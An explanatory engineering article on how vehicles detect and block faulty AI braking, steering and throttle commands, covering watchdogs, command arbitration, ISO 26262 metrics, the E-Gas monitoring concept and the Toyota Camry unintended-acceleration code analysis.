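# When a Vehicle Cannot Stop a Faulty AI Command: Watchdogs, Command Arbitration and Functional Safety

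## How an AI command reaches the brakes and steering, and what can stop it

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one or more vehicle functions, such as braking. ECUs control actuators, the devices that turn commands into physical action, such as a brake booster that raises the pressure in the brake lines or an electric motor that steers the front wheels. For most of the car's history, commands came from the driver's feet or hands. In many cars they can now also come from an AI system, a program that has learned from data to interpret camera and radar signals, or speech. The system requests braking, steering, drive torque or a change to the lights.

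Some of those requests are anomalous commands, meaning instructions to a vehicle part that are wrong for the situation, whatever the cause, such as full braking on an empty motorway. Engineers in functional safety, the discipline that deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, put several kinds of barrier between such a command and the actuator. A watchdog is a timer or chip that resets or shuts off a computer that stops reporting correctly. A safety monitor is a separate component that checks another component's commands and can block or replace them. Command arbitration is a software rule or circuit that determines which of several competing commands the actuator follows.

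### What each kind of system can command

Driver assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate while a person supervises. They occupy Levels 1 and 2 of the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules, covers Level 2 systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation holds the driver responsible at all times and gives the driver's inputs priority. Braking harder than the system does cancels its control of speed, and the driver must be able to override its steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers grow less attentive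 as the system improves, and that newer rules permitting hands-off driving still rely on them to intervene in a split second.

Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) perform the whole driving task. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, a person must take over at Level 3 when the system demands it, while Level 4 allows driverless operation under limited conditions. No occupant of a Level 4 vehicle is therefore responsible for catching a false braking command. The vehicle must handle its own failure and reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it seeks when it cannot continue its trip. The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles were adopted only on 24 June 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

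A cabin voice assistant turns speech into requests for functions such as lights, wipers and windows, and it usually has no route to the brakes or steering. It can still create a hazard, for example by turning off the headlights at night. The driver then has to intervene by using a switch, which works only if the car has one and it overrides the assistant.

### The path of one braking command

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a clear motorway, and its AI model classifies the shadow of a bridge as a stationary lorry. The documentation for Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, shows how this mistake would reach the brakes.

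Perception software merges the data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects, which now includes the lorry. The planner produces a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point) in which the speed drops to zero before the lorry. In Autoware's *Control component design*, a trajectory follower computes the steering with one controller and the velocity and acceleration with another. It combines them into a single control command that specifies the target tyre angle and its rate of change, and the target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The command doesn't specify brake pressure, because the software has to suit many vehicles.

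The vehicle command gate then arbitrates between commands from the trajectory follower, a remote or local operator, and the emergency commands of a minimal risk manoeuvre, selecting one source. It also limits abnormal values, such as a sudden steering change. An adapter converts the selected command into values the vehicle can use. For braking, it uses a table called the brake map to look up the pedal value for the current speed and requested deceleration. It uses a corresponding map for steering. The vehicle interface then sends the result to the vehicle, in many cars over the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, shared wiring that carries short messages between vehicle computers. Autoware's *Vehicle interface* lists separate commands for the turn indicators, hazard lights and doors. When the command is to brake, the brake ECU drives its actuator and the car slows down.

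Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* specification sets a rate of 33 commands per second, or about one every 30 milliseconds, and only the latest command applies. If the velocity and acceleration in a command contradict each other, which value takes precedence depends on the vehicle.

Other designs merge several of these stages. An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into throttle, brake and steering values, without a separately programmed planner. Some carmakers run such a model alongside conventional software. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, for example, runs an end-to-end AI system in parallel with a "classical safety stack", according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, an article from the chipmaker that supplies both.

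The false braking command could meet a barrier at any of these points:

| Point on the path | What could block the command | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A second type of sensor that registers an empty road | An error common to both sensors, or one in the software that merges them |
| Planner | A monitor that tests the manoeuvre before the car carries it out | A manoeuvre that is sensible if the lorry is real |
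| Control software | Checkers that compare the command with the trajectory | A command that follows a wrong trajectory exactly |
| Command gate | Selection of another source; limits on abrupt changes | A wrong value within the limits |
| Vehicle interface | Limits on range; refusal of AI commands in manual mode | A wrong value within range while the AI is in control |
| Network | A filter between the AI computer and the brake ECU | Any message that the filter's rules allow |
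| Brake ECU | Plausibility checks of its own | A hard stop of the kind a real emergency would need |
| Actuator | The driver's controls; a circuit that removes power | Everything, if the car lacks such a path |

The early barriers can use a description of the road, but it often comes from the same sensors and software that caused the mistake. A brake ECU, near the actuator, may be independent of the AI computer, but it receives only a number, which does not show whether the AI is responding to a real lorry or a phantom one.

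*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor at the planner that predicts where a high-level command would lead and switches to a fallback controller if the predicted outcome fails its tests. Such monitors matter more as learned models take over planning. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most public work on end-to-end driving improves benchmark results but offers no formal guarantee of safety, and it expects that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms to monitor or constrain the model.

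### Hardware faults, software errors and wrong judgments

The same full-braking message can have different causes. A bit in the AI computer's memory may flip from 0 to 1 and turn a request for light braking into one for full braking. A programmer may have entered a wrong value in the brake map. Or the model may misread a shadow even though the hardware and code are working as intended.

Unlike a software error or a wrong AI judgment, a flipped memory cell is a hardware-level fault. The term covers faults in chips, memory, wiring, power supply and actuators. It also covers missing physical paths for intervention, where nothing has broken but the designers included no circuit through which a second computer or the driver could interrupt the AI computer's request. A software error is a mistake in the program, so every car with that version has it. A wrong AI judgment is a failure of the learned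 model on working hardware.

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) similarly separates random hardware faults, systematic faults (design errors in software or hardware) and performance limitations, such as failing to detect an object in poor light. It adds a source of danger outside the car's electronics, the operational situation, such as another driver's careless manoeuvre. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, concentrates on random and systematic faults, which engineers can in principle find, fix or tolerate. The paper argues that performance limitations always remain to some degree and show up only in particular situations.

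These faults need different remedies. A second, identical computer helps if a chip in the first one fails, but not if the brake map is wrong, because both computers hold the same map. Similarly, two copies of one model will probably misread the same shadow. Two different designs might avoid this, but then somebody has to decide what happens when they disagree. Törngren and colleagues looked at safety reports from General Motors and Waymo and found little detail on how either company resolved such conflicts.

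A range limit or a checksum (a number computed from a message to reveal damage) will usually catch a randomly corrupted command, but an attacker who knows the limits can stay inside them, compute a valid checksum and wait for the worst moment. The attacker does not need to reach the brake ECU. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that interference with even a single sensor can mislead the decision software. Safety engineers can often treat two independent hardware failures in the same second as very unlikely, but an attacker can target both parts at once. UN Regulation No 171 therefore requires manufacturers to consider cyber-attacks as well as malfunctions and the misjudgments of a fault-free system.

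### Five conditions for stopping a command

To stop an anomalous command, a vehicle needs a detector that recognizes the fault and keeps working despite it. The detector must also have authority over the actuator and stop the command in time, and the vehicle must have a safe state to enter. If any of these conditions fails, the command can get through or the stop itself can be dangerous.

How easily a fault can be detected depends heavily on how it affects the AI computer's commands. If the computer freezes while the car is braking for a real queue of traffic, its commands stop, and a simple timer is enough to detect the fault. Under Autoware's specification, the vehicle then makes an emergency stop. The phantom lorry is harder to detect because the computer keeps sending punctual, well-formed commands 33 times a second. Catching it takes a monitor that checks what the AI perceives. *Connected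 Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes two of these, one for the function of the perception system and one for anomalies such as surroundings absent from its training. However, Törngren and colleagues warn that a more defensive backup perception system can create new hazards through false alarms. A false alarm can itself trigger the needless hard braking that the monitor is meant to prevent.

A monitor cannot catch a fault that also disables the monitor. If the AI computer and its monitor share one power supply, a voltage drop can corrupt a braking command and switch off the monitor at the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several parts that are meant to back each other up. Törngren and colleagues divide fault detection between a main channel and a supervisor, but they assign common-cause faults to neither and rely on good design practice to prevent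 them.

Sharing information with the system it checks can undermine a safeguard, just as sharing power can. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places a guard with five explicit rules between a driving model and the actuators, but the guard relies on the model's own outputs for information about the scene. It can correct a model that detects a pedestrian and fails to brake, but it probably can't respond to a pedestrian missing from those outputs.

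A monitor's authority to stop a command is easy to overlook, because a diagram may show the monitor without showing what its output connects to. If a radar unit correctly registered an empty road during the phantom braking but could only light a warning lamp, the car would still brake. Autoware's control checkers can do somewhat more. They report diagnostics to the rest of the system, and the command gate can then switch to an emergency command. The checkers can therefore stop a command only if the parts between them and the gate also work. The driver's authority is also limited. When a car brakes for no reason, the brake pedal is the wrong control, and under UN Regulation No 171 the driver would have to press the accelerator or switch the assistance off.

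The standard measure of the time available is the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the earliest hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Full braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second. If a monitor cancels a false full-braking command after a tenth of a second, the car has lost about 3 km/h and the passengers feel a jolt. If the driver has to respond instead and takes a second and a half, the car has lost about 43 km/h by the time the driver regains control. A car following one second behind with equal brakes is sure to avoid a collision only if its driver brakes within a second. Törngren and colleagues include the time limit in their test for safety, which counts a driving scenario as safe only while R(m, Δt) < R_max. Here R is the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds given the observed surroundings m, Δt is a reasonable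 time to react, and R_max is the highest risk the designers accept.

Once the vehicle has blocked the command, it needs to reach a safe state, a condition without unreasonable risk that the system enters after a fault. With an attentive driver, releasing the brakes and handing back control may be good enough for the phantom lorry. In a driverless car, the same release would leave the vehicle coasting at 100 km/h with nothing controlling it. Törngren and colleagues note that stopping could also be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. A driverless car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep performing a function after a fault, whereas a fail-safe system switches the function off. It needs enough working sensing, braking and steering to get out of the way.

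Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues simulated such a manoeuvre in *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023). The power steering fails in one car in a line of automated vehicles, and a separate safety channel takes over and steers the car to the road shoulder. They compared braking immediately, while still in the lane, with braking only after leaving it. The simulation starts after the car has detected and classified the fault, so it addresses the last condition but barely the first. The wider literature has a similar gap. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls fail-safe supervision an open research problem and finds that current designs rarely connect their fallback manoeuvres to what regulators mean by a minimal risk condition.

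## ISO 26262 and the three-level throttle monitor

Most carmakers follow the ISO 26262 standard when deciding how much protection a vehicle needs against electronic faults. The standard is not a law, but *Sichere Software im Antriebsstrang* (Drenkhahn, 2017), a lecture from the parts supplier Schaeffler, treats its safety measures as the state of the art, which manufacturers must consider because of product liability. German carmakers developed E-Gas, a concept for monitoring electronic throttles, years before the standard's first edition appeared in 2011, and it still serves as a model for other drive systems. Both E-Gas and the standard deal with random hardware faults and software errors, but neither offers much protection against an AI model that runs exactly as programmed and misjudges the road.

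### From a hazard to a safety mechanism

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers take a function, such as producing drive torque, and list the ways it can go wrong: too much torque, too little, or torque that comes too late, in reverse or without a request. They combine each malfunction with driving situations and grade each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often a car is in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how hard it is for the driver or other people on the road to avoid the harm.

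Together the grades determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets the required rigour from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard has a table for this, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer as long as none of them is zero. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Drenkhahn's examples show how the grading works for unintended acceleration. Cars are often on country roads (E4), a crash there can be life-threatening (S3), and the driver can usually keep control by braking (C1). The grades add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's summary of the German document, gives the same rating.

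The C1 in that sum assumes a driver. In a driverless car nobody is ready to press the brake pedal, so controllability goes to C3, the total rises to 10, and the same throttle fault becomes an ASIL D hazard. *An Overview of ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety* (Lindland, 2023) therefore assigns ASIL D to all steering, acceleration and braking at automation Levels 3 to 5.

Engineers then assign the ASIL to a safety goal, a top-level statement of what the vehicle must prevent. The E-Gas goal is to prevent unintended acceleration, which means detecting it and bringing the car into a controllable state in time. Engineers divide the goal into requirements for individual parts. Each requirement leads to a safety mechanism, the circuit or code that detects a fault and acts on it.

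A few safety goals can produce many requirements. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018) derives five safety goals and 204 safety requirements for the electronic throttle of a diesel vehicle. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the same process to a system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane, which is close to the case of an AI steering command. The summary from NHTSA (2018), the US road safety agency, also lists five goals, but only 47 functional safety requirements. The two studies may have counted different kinds of requirement, so the lower number does not show that lane centering is the easier problem.

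Developing a whole system to a high ASIL is expensive, so the standard allows engineers to split the ASIL between redundant parts that serve the same goal. An ASIL B system can consist of two ASIL A subsystems. For highly automated cars, Lindland describes two complete paths from the sensors to the steering and brakes, each built to ASIL B, which together satisfy ASIL D. Engineers can add a third path of ordinary automotive quality, for use only in an emergency stop. The split is valid only if the parts are independent. Drenkhahn notes that companies often put software of different ASILs on the same processor core to save money, and they then have to isolate the programs from each other in memory and timing.

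### The hardware targets for ASIL D

For electronic hardware, ISO 26262 sets three numerical targets.

A single-point fault violates the safety goal on its own. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* defines the single-point fault metric as the percentage of possible single defects that the design can tolerate, weighted by their likelihood. ASIL D requires at least 99% for this metric.

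The second concerns latent faults. If the monitor breaks, the car still drives normally until the main computer fails too. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a latent fault as one that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not notice within a set interval. For ASIL D, the latent fault metric must be at least 90%, according to *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*.

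The third is the rate at which random hardware faults violate the safety goal, which must be below one per hundred million hours of operation. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, that allows about four violations of each safety goal a year across the fleet.

With λ for a failure rate, the two percentages are:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − λ(single-point) / λ(total)

Latent fault metric = 1 − λ(latent) / (λ(total) − λ(single-point))

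A hypothetical throttle controller shows how the targets interact. Suppose its main computer has 1,000 faults per billion hours, all dangerous if not caught, and the monitor catches 99.5% of them. The remaining five per billion hours count as single-point faults. The monitor's shut-off path fails 200 times per billion hours, and nobody ever tests it.

| Measure | ASIL D target | Result for the invented controller |
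|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 99% | 1 − 5/1,200 = 99.6%, a pass |
| Latent fault metric | At least 90% | 1 − 200/1,195 = 83.3%, a fail |
| Random hardware failure rate | Below 10 per billion hours | About 5.8 per billion hours, a pass |

The last figure is the sum of the five faults that get past the monitor and 0.8 double failures. Over a service life of 8,000 hours, the chance that the shut-off path has already failed averages 0.08%, and 0.08% of the main computer's 1,000 faults is 0.8. For real designs, analysts can get this number from a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazardous event down to failures of individual parts through AND and OR gates, as in In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*.

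Double failures are so rare here that the failure rate alone would never require a test of the shut-off path, but the latent fault metric does. If the car tests the path at every start, it can detect a failed path, and the design meets the metric.

A large computer can meet the percentage targets and still exceed the failure-rate limit. If the main computer had 5,000 faults per billion hours and the monitor caught 99.5% of them, the single-point fault metric would barely change, but 25 faults per billion hours would get through, well over the limit. AI driving computers contain far more circuitry than engine controllers, so the failure-rate limit is likely to be harder for them to meet than the percentage targets.

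Chipmakers publish such figures for their products, but they calculate them using assumptions about the rest of the car. 董 (2026), in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, a Chinese trade report, relays a warning about this from the safety team at the chipmaker Novosense. A chip's safety manual may assume that an external watchdog supervises it. If the carmaker uses the chip's internal watchdog instead, the metrics no longer hold for that car. Road tests are unlikely to expose the difference, since they can't reproduce most faults inside a chip. China's new mandatory standards for emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving therefore require a review of the functional safety documents.

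All three targets cover only random hardware faults. Microchip's definitions describe systematic failures, such as programming errors, as mathematically unpredictable, so the totals exclude them. The totals also exclude errors of judgment, so hardware could meet every ASIL D target while running a driving model that misread a lane marking once an hour.

### The third edition is still a draft

ISO (2018) published the second edition in December 2018, and it remains in force. The third is at the stage where national standards bodies vote on a draft. On 14 October 2026, ISO (2026) opened ballots on Part 5, which covers hardware, and Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management. The Part 5 ballot lasts twelve weeks, so voting runs into early January 2027.

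UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that needed an update. The draft's scope still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. It also exempts systems already in development when the new edition comes out, so the 2018 text will apply to many new cars for years.

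### How E-Gas monitors a throttle

In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls the air flowing into the engine. Electronic throttles replaced the cable with pedal sensors, a computer and a small motor, so a computer fault could open the valve without the driver pressing the pedal. Volkswagen, Audi, Daimler, BMW, Porsche and several suppliers released the first version of E-Gas in 2002 to standardize protection against such faults.

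A common way to build such protection is to put the function on one processor and its monitor on another. Drenkhahn describes E-Gas as a cheaper variant of that pattern and considers full redundancy too expensive for cars. The cheaper variant is acceptable because a stopped engine is usually harmless, since the driver can roll to the side of the road and use the mechanical brakes. The system only needs to reliably detect a dangerous fault and switch off.

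**Level 1** is the engine control. It reads the pedal, calculates the torque and operates the throttle. It also checks its sensors and actuators for plausibility. The pedal needs two sensors for this because, with only one, a false reading would make every later check unreliable.

**Level 2** is a separate program that compares the engine's torque with a limit. In the Porsche patent *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011), the program derives the highest acceptable torque from the driver's request and the actual torque from measured engine variables. Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly, asking for 60 newton metres (Nm), and a corrupted number in level 1 opens the throttle far enough for 200 Nm. Level 2 calculates a permitted maximum of perhaps 75 Nm, including some tolerance. The actual torque is far above that, so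 level 2 triggers a reaction such as cutting the fuel.

Level 2 needs to calculate only an upper limit, without the full engine calculation's corrections for temperature, emissions and smooth gear changes. Its program can therefore be short, and it is unlikely to contain the same mistake as the much longer code in level 1. This means level 2 can catch software errors as well as corrupted data.

**Level 3** exists because levels 1 and 2 normally run on the same computer, and a broken processor could corrupt both. A separate monitoring chip sends the computer test questions and checks the answers. If the answers are wrong, the chip can switch off the throttle's power stage over its own line, without relying on the computer. A spring then returns the valve to a nearly closed position. Texas Instruments shows how to place level 1 on one processing unit of a chip and level 2 on another, but level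 3 still needs an external device.

*EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's account of the document, lists its 17 development guidelines. One addresses the latent fault in the example above by requiring the car to test its redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle. In Drenkhahn's description, software deliberately triggers the external watchdog and checks whether the shut-off works.

Under other guidelines, the system first treats a fault as "assumed" and confirms it, for instance by waiting to see if it persists, so that a brief electrical disturbance doesn't stop the engine. It then responds in stages and may stop the engine only when no other controllable reaction is available. Saab's *Safety-related torque limitation, 7x* documents a production example in which some throttle faults reduce the maximum engine torque to 170 or 140 Nm, but the car can still be driven home.

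*EGAS Architecture Concept* recommends this single computing channel with added diagnosis for ASIL B and below, and prefers two channels for ASIL C and D. It also suggests that designers of automated cars look to aviation for systems that keep working after a fault. In the worst case, E-Gas can only shut down, which may be dangerous in a car with no driver for the reasons given in section 1.

### What each kind of watchdog misses

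The level 3 questions are one of three common ways for a watchdog to check a computer. Each method requires more evidence than the last that the computer is healthy, but all three leave some faults undetected.

| Watchdog | What the computer must do | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Send a signal before a deadline | A computer that has frozen or lost power | A program that runs too fast; a dead task, if another part of the program still sends the signal |
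| Window | Send the signal neither too early nor too late | The same, and most programs stuck in a fast loop | Wrong results that arrive on time |
| Question-and-answer | Return the correct answer to a changing question, on time | Many faults in the processor and in the order of program steps | Faults in circuits or data that the test doesn't use; errors in the program's design |

The signal to a timeout watchdog proves only that the code sending it is still running. If a hardware timer triggers that code, the signal can continue after the important tasks have stopped. Drenkhahn gives this as part of the probable explanation for a fatal Toyota crash. Engineers reduce the problem by monitoring program flow, so that the watchdog receives its signal only if every task has run in the right order.

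A watchdog also needs its own clock. If it shares one with the computer and that clock runs at half speed, the computer's signals and the watchdog's deadlines slow down together, so the watchdog detects no fault. Drenkhahn therefore specifies an external chip with its own quartz oscillator and voltage monitoring.

A question-and-answer watchdog comes closest to testing whether the computer can still calculate, but it tests only the circuits used to answer its questions. In an AI driving computer, a conventional processor core may answer the questions while a separate accelerator runs the neural network, in which case correct answers would be little evidence that the accelerator works. Even a test that covered every circuit could not detect the phantom lorry from section 1, because the computer that produces it has no hardware fault.

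### A steering fault with 0.77 seconds available

The fault tolerant time interval from section 1 also limits how long detection can take. Lindland describes how designers divide that interval among the hardware and software functions that have to respond.

Take a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, which leaves 0.9 metres on each side. A steering fault accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s². Starting from no sideways speed, it covers a distance of ½at² in the time t, so it reaches the edge of the lane after

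t = √(2 × 0.9 / 3) ≈ 0.77 seconds.

If entering the next lane counts as the hazardous event, that is the whole interval. The durations in this budget are assumptions for illustration and don't come from any production car:

| Stage | Assumed duration | Time since the fault | Distance moved sideways | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: 15 bad readings in a row, one every 10 milliseconds | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 0.03 m | 0.45 m/s |
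| Communication: the stop message reaches the steering ECU | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 0.06 m | 0.60 m/s |
| Actuator release: power is off and the motor's force has faded | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 0.14 m | 0.90 m/s |
| Reserve | 0.47 s | 0.77 s | | |

The safety mechanism finishes with 0.47 seconds to spare, but the car is not yet safe. After the motor releases the steering, the front wheels straighten, yet the car still points slightly towards the next lane and drifts that way at 0.9 m/s. Somebody or something has to steer it back, and if that correction is as strong as the fault was, it must begin within 0.7 seconds of the release to keep the car from crossing the line.

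A driver with both hands on the wheel might manage that, but the driver in section 1, who took a second and a half to respond, would not. Detection, communication and release would together have to take less than 0.18 seconds to leave that driver enough time, and detection alone takes 0.15 seconds here. The designers could confirm the fault with fewer readings, but that would cause more false alarms, and each one would switch off steering that was working properly. In a driverless car, a second steering controller has to take over.

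### An AI steering command has no pedal to compare with

The budget above assumes that 15 readings are enough to tell a wrong steering movement from a right one. For a throttle, a similar assumption is reasonable. Two cheap sensors can measure the pedal position, which shows what the driver wants independently of the engine computer. The monitor only has to check for too much torque, and when the result is uncertain it can reduce the torque with little risk.

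A steering command from an AI has none of these advantages. The right steering angle depends on the road, the traffic and the intended route, and it can be wrong in either direction. No default is harmless either, since going straight in a bend takes the car off the road. Engineers can keep level 3 of E-Gas almost unchanged for an AI computer, but they have no obvious way to build level 2.

The simplest substitute is a fixed limit on sideways acceleration. But a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 3 m/s² to follow a bend with a radius of 260 metres, and any limit that allows this also lets through the fault in the timing example.

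The monitor could instead compare the steering angle with the command, which would catch a faulty motor or angle sensor. *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions*, from the German engineering company IAV, describes a related case in which diagnostics identify implausible data from a steering sensor and switch to a second sensor that uses a different technology. IAV has also adapted the three-level concept to the steering and brakes of driverless vehicles. These checks detect faults in how a command is carried out. If the AI steers towards a lane that doesn't exist, the car can still follow the command with its sensors and motor all working correctly.

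The monitor needs its own information about the road to check the command itself. A second camera that tracks the lane markings would supply a reference, and in ordinary lane keeping it could work nearly as well as the pedal does. But when the AI has a good reason to leave the lane, such as avoiding a fallen ladder or following cones through roadworks, the monitor would block the correct manoeuvre. Recognizing such exceptions takes a second system that also detects ladders and cones, which turns the simple monitor into another driving system with errors of its own. In aircraft, several redundant systems can vote and the majority decides, but IAV considers that very costly for mass-produced cars.

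When the AI drives, the driver's foot is off the pedal, so a level 2 monitor that relied on the pedal alone would block every request to accelerate. The monitor therefore has to accept the AI's request as legitimate and calculate the permitted torque from it. Under the E-Gas guidelines (*EGAS Architecture Concept*), the control unit that sends a torque request has to ensure that its content is right, while the engine controller checks only that the message is intact and up to date. If the AI misses a red light and requests full acceleration towards a junction, the engine controller will detect no fault, because the message is valid and the engine delivers exactly the requested torque.

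Under ISO 26262, that missed red light may not count as a malfunction. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover mistakes by a system that works as designed, and *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) outlines the scope of both. The engine controller has no camera, so any check for the red light has to happen before the request leaves the AI computer.

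## Toyota's electronic throttle and the watchdog that missed dead tasks

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, drove a 2005 Toyota Camry off an Oklahoma motorway and could not stop at the end of the exit ramp. The car crossed a road and hit an embankment, seriously injuring Bookout and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and the Schwarz family sued Toyota, and the case went to a jury in October 2013. In his slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the plaintiffs' software expert Michael Barr argues that a program controlling the throttle had probably stopped running and that four layers of protection had failed to deal with it.

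The Camry had no AI system, but its throttle computer is a useful case because it had layered fail-safes like those engineers now build around AI computers, and because two outside teams read its source code and published much of what they found, which carmakers rarely allow. In Barr's account, the fault can start when a hardware error flips a bit of memory or when one program overwrites another's data. In both cases, he blames design choices for the lack of any effective response.

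### Two processors and 24 tasks

Toyota introduced its electronic throttle on the Camry in the 2002 model year. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), a study done for NHTSA, gives the fullest public description of the system. The engine computer contains two processors. The main one reads the accelerator pedal, calculates how far to open the throttle, and controls fuel injection and ignition. The second, a monitor chip, converts the sensor signals into numbers, passes them to the main processor and checks some of its work.

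The throttle motor has power only while both processors enable it. If either withdraws its signal, springs return the valve to 6.5 degrees, slightly more open than at a warm idle. The monitor chip could therefore physically stop a wrong throttle command, but it did not calculate the throttle angle itself, so it had nothing to compare with the main processor's figure.

NASA identified five fail-safe modes, ranging from a "limp home" mode that limited the throttle opening to switching the engine off. The broadest protection was a fuel cut. If either of the two pedal sensors indicated that the driver's foot was off the accelerator, the software withheld fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute. This would work even if the throttle valve were jammed open.

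The main processor's software consists of 24 tasks, small programs that take turns running under an operating system's control. Some run at fixed intervals and others at particular points in the engine's rotation, for example to fire a spark plug. All 24 are meant to keep running. The court kept the name of one task confidential, so it was called "Task X" at the trial. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, Barr testified that Task X was the "kitchen-sink" task because it handled the throttle calculation, the cruise control and many of the fail-safes.

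### How one dead task could hold the throttle open

Barr and his colleagues had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months, in a guarded room in Maryland. He was not a neutral investigator, because lawyers for people suing Toyota had hired him (Barr, 2013, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*).

His argument begins with a table in which the operating system records which tasks are active. If one bit in that table changes, the operating system stops running the corresponding task until the engine computer restarts. The other 23 tasks keep running.

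While Task X is running, it calculates a throttle command every 8 milliseconds and writes it to memory. A separate motor control task reads that command and moves the valve. If Task X dies when the command is 20%, the motor task keeps reading 20% and holds the valve there, whatever the driver does with the accelerator. The cruise control switches also stop working. Memory corruption can also change the stored command. Barr argues that a single corruption could both kill Task X and open the throttle, because faulty data in one place tends to cause damage in others.

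The fail-safes should have caught this, but all five modes, including the fuel cut, ran inside Task X. A fault containment region is a part of a system within which one fault can disable everything but beyond which it should not spread. Toyota had put the throttle calculation and its safeguards in the same region, so if Task X died, both were lost in a common-cause failure. Most of the diagnostic trouble codes, the fault records a mechanic reads afterwards, also depended on Task X.

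Barr gives two reasons why the bit might change. The first is a random flip in the memory chip. Toyota protected many variables against this by "mirroring" them, which meant storing a second copy with every bit inverted and comparing the two on reading. But Barr found no mirror for the operating system's task table or the throttle command. The main processor's memory also lacked error detection and correction (EDAC), circuitry that repairs single flipped bits.

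The other reason is a software bug that writes to the wrong place. Barr lists six types of defect that can corrupt memory and reports finding all six. The one he documents most closely concerns the stack, the memory where running functions keep temporary data. The stack grows whenever one function calls another, and Toyota had set aside 4,096 bytes for it. Barr calculated that it could be 94% full in the worst case, leaving about 250 bytes. He attributed Toyota's lower estimate to mistakes such as ignoring some 350 functions. If the stack overflows, it overwrites the adjacent memory, which in this computer held the operating system's data.

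Barr's figure of 94% stack usage excludes functions that call themselves, whose memory use is difficult to limit. For the stack to overflow, those functions would have to use up the last 250 bytes. The calculation therefore shows that the margin was thin where Toyota believed it was wide, but it doesn't show that the stack ever overflowed on the road.

Much of the rest of Barr's evidence is about the general quality of the code. He counted 67 functions that were, by a common measure, too complex to test properly, and more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, the car industry's rules for writing C code. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor who also testified for the plaintiffs, cited a rule of thumb of one major bug for every 30 violations. That would predict about 2,700 major bugs, although the engine computer worked normally for most owners. The figures are a good reason to distrust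 the code, but they can't show what went wrong in a particular car.

### Why the watchdog and the monitor chip could miss it

The Camry's watchdog had the weakness described in section 2. According to Barr, a hardware timer triggered the code that kept the watchdog from resetting the processor. That code ran as an interrupt, a short routine for which the processor pauses its current work. It did not depend on the task table, so it would have run on schedule after Task X died. According to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*, the same holds for most task failures. Barr testified that Toyota had designed the watchdog to detect an overloaded processor and had never meant it to detect a dead task. He also thought it detected overloads poorly, since one could last up to 1.5 seconds before a reset.

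NASA instead says that the lowest-priority task restarts the watchdog timer, so a reset means the processor no longer has time for its least urgent work. The vehicle tests described below fit Barr's version better. Killing the "idle task", presumably the lowest in priority given its name, triggered no response in at least one test, while killing the task that runs every millisecond did trigger the watchdog. Even if NASA's description is right, the watchdog would have missed the death of Task X, because a dead task uses no processor time and so leaves more for the lowest-priority task.

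Program-flow monitoring, described in section 2, was already a known remedy, and Barr considered the watchdog in Toyota's 2005 Prius better than the Camry's. The operating system also returned error codes that could have revealed a problem with a task, but the Camry's software discarded most of them.

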